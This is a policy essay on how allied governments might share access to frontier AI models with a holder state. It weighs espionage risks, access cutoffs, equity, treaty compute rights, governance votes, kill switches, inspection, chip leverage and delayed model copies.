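Allies have a long history of spying on one another. In 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who was selling secrets to Israel. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Germany then sought a mutual no-spy agreement with the United States, but the talks failed.

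The closest precedent for a shared AI model is probably Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, and they could read many of its customers' messages because the machines had deliberate weaknesses. Some of those customers were NATO members. The customers had relied on a supplier they could not inspect properly.

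A partner that sends questions to an American model takes a similar risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that a state at the centre of a network can cut others off or watch what passes through. A trade ministry that used an American model to prepare for talks with Washington might reveal its negotiating position. Hosting the model on the ministry's own isolated machines would prevent this, but it would put the weights abroad. Confidential computing could hide the questions while keeping the weights in the United States, if the ministry trusted the chips.

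Partners might also spy on the holder. An ally would probably want training methods most, because its own companies could keep using them. Such a theft would do less direct harm than one by China, but the ally could hardly admit to having the stolen methods, so it could not ask the coalition to help protect them. A rival might then steal them from the ally, which the holder didn't know had them.

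The coalition's structure affects both the allies' motive and their opportunity to spy on one another. Allies have the most to gain from stealing when each runs a national project, because their companies compete. If every ally already has a copy, there is almost nothing left worth stealing. A joint site lets each government place spies next to the others' researchers, but if the researchers share their results anyway, the spies would mostly learn about the other governments.

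A guaranteed service probably causes less trouble than any of these if partners find it good enough, because they would have less reason to steal the model. They would still want to know what the holder was keeping from them. A right to inspect could let them learn some of this lawfully, though inspectors can also spy.

### When the holder cuts access

The June order applied to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out. Canada and Britain also belong to the Five Eyes, so an ally can't assume that belonging to an older partnership puts it in the core for AI. Only a core member with the weights on its own machines can be sure it won't end up in the outer ring.

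Satellite navigation is both an encouraging and a discouraging precedent. The United States let the world use GPS without giving anyone else control of the satellites, but it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo partly for that reason. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances about a capability controlled by one state are never fully credible, even between allies. They think the problem is worse for AI, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

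But Europe did not stop using GPS or leave NATO. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and most modern phones can use both systems. The doubtful promise led to expensive duplication, but the alliance survived. Something similar may be starting with AI. According to The News International, French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. A coalition can survive a good deal of this hedging, but if each hedge grows into a frontier project with its own weights, the coalition will have several sites to defend anyway.

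Members of a project without the United States would face the same problem with whichever country hosted the main data centre. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology altogether. That is plausible as long as the members decide by vote, but the host government could still send police to the data centre.

### What would make a holder keep its word?

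Suppose that cooperation with its partners is worth C a year to the holder, that the holder expects to need them for another T years, and that they could impose a penalty P if it broke its promise. If breaking the promise would gain it G, a holder that cares only about its own interests keeps its word when

C × T + P > G

Suppose, using invented values, that cooperation is worth 20 a year to the holder for five years, the penalty for breaking its promise is 10, and the gain from breaking it is 60. The holder keeps its word, because it would lose 110 to gain 60. Now suppose a crisis makes exclusive use of a new model worth 150, and the holder expects AI to make its partners unnecessary within two years. The holder would then lose only 50 by breaking its promise, so it does better by breaking it. To prevent that, the partners would need to raise the penalty from 10 to more than 110.

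A holder's good record in ordinary years is little evidence of how it will behave in a crisis, because that is when it gains more from cheating and needs its partners less. Substitutes for possessing the weights therefore have to work even after the holder has decided that it can do without its partners.

#### Equity

Shares give a partner money and perhaps some influence but almost no technical knowledge, so open global investment is unusually good for secrecy. A pension fund in Oslo can own part of an AI company without anyone at the fund seeing the model weights. However, a public company has to disclose more about its business, which could reveal its plans to competitors.

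Foreign shareholders also have better legal protection than foreign users. If the US government took over the company, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, including to foreign owners, though sanctions laws let it freeze foreigners' assets in an emergency. But shares don't carry a right to use the model. The government could leave foreigners' shares alone and still bar foreigners from the service, as it did in June. A country that owned shares could therefore still lose access to the model when it needed it to defend against a cyberattack.

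Some protections for investors would weaken security. Supporters of open global investment suggest spreading data centres, and perhaps weights, across several countries so that the American government could not easily seize everything. This would also make theft by another government easier.

#### Treaty rights to computing power

A treaty could promise each partner a share of the computing power at a joint site. Computing time isn't a secret, so the holder could share it without revealing its weights or methods. A partner could use its share to run open-weight models or train models of its own.

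In American courts, however, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. Britain had already learned how little it could rely on a wartime promise when Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946. A partner with a legal right to computers in Texas would also have trouble enforcing that right during a crisis.

Chips in the partner's own country are a better guarantee, unless the holder can disable them. Belfield describes a security feature called remote enforcement, in which a chip stops working or slows down unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. The feature would discourage smuggling by letting the issuer disable diverted chips, but the issuer could also disable an ally's chips. A partner that wanted computing power as insurance would have to refuse the feature or share control over the certificates.

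#### Seats in governance

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. The others could never outvote it, since they would have at most 48% of the votes.

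The encryption follows a different rule that lets any six founders unlock the weights, so six allies could in principle do so without the United States. Congress would probably raise this concern before approving the treaty.

Forethought also proposes kill switches in the data centres, accessible to the leaders of every founding member, in case the United States seizes the project after creating AGI. If any one government could use the switches, spies in any of nine capitals would have a way to stop the project. One fix is to have the eight partners send the data centres regular signed messages, and to let the machines run as long as at least three partners keep sending them. Six partners would then have to stop sending messages to shut the project down.

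These switches are more likely than a vote to survive a crisis, because they don't depend on anyone obeying the rules. But the American half of the computers would still be in buildings that American forces could enter. The switches would have to be built so deeply into the chips that engineers could not bypass them, and the designers would probably be American. Even if a switch worked perfectly and took the model away from the United States, the allies would still not have one to use.

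#### Inspection

Inspectors can check whether the holder has a stronger model than it admits, whether it is training a new one and whether it reads partners' questions. Belfield notes that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run was due, how long it would last and what data it would use. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware protecting the weights could also help verify commitments about how a model is deployed and who has access to it.

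A holder can expel inspectors when they become inconvenient, much as the White House had companies exclude Britain's institute in September. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

Expelling inspectors at least warns everyone. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb nearly four years later, in October 2006. An AI holder that expelled inspectors might already have the model it wanted to hide, so its partners could have only weeks to prepare.

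#### Mutual dependence on chips

Allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, memory or people. Forethought's note argues that threats that now seem unlikely would become more plausible if governments believed one of them was about to gain control of superintelligence. Belfield thinks allies could even start a rival project without the United States, but he calls this a distant second-best and doubts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk losing American military protection to join it.

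A chip embargo also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, factories could keep using the ones they had, and American data centres would keep running on chips already installed. Stopping deliveries of finished chips or memory would hurt sooner, but would not switch off a model. The holder would have good reason to settle a dispute that lasted five years, but might win a six-month crisis before the shortage mattered.

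The chip threat still helps in ordinary times because it discourages another casual cut-off like the one in June. It can deter a holder that expects to need new chips every year, but it is weakest against one that believes its current computers are enough to win.

### Copies that arrive late

Equity and governance seats cannot preserve a partner's access to a model if the holder is determined to cut it off. A partner with computing power in its own country and a model to run on it can keep operating after a cutoff. The remaining question is how capable that model can be without being of much use to a thief.

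A holder could give partners a copy of each model once the nearest rival had a model as capable. Based on the gaps measured in late 2026, the delay would be about three months for most work and six or seven for cybersecurity, or somewhat longer if the published figures understate the American lead. A rival that stole the copy would then gain little. The partner could keep the copy on an isolated machine as a backup and use the holder's newest model through an account.

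By design, the late copy would be only about as good as the best model a rival had. If the rival had published that model's weights, the partner could download a similar model for free. The late copy would still be worth having because it would work with the partner's existing software and would not come from a Chinese developer, and a careful ministry might keep both models.

Criminals and terrorists may remain far behind the rival state, so the holder would have to withhold any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, however old. The copy would also be least useful to partners if the holder's lead suddenly grew, which is when they would most fear being left behind. If the lead went from seven months to two years, the holder's delay in sharing models would grow too, and a partner's copy would keep its ministries working but leave them far behind the holder.
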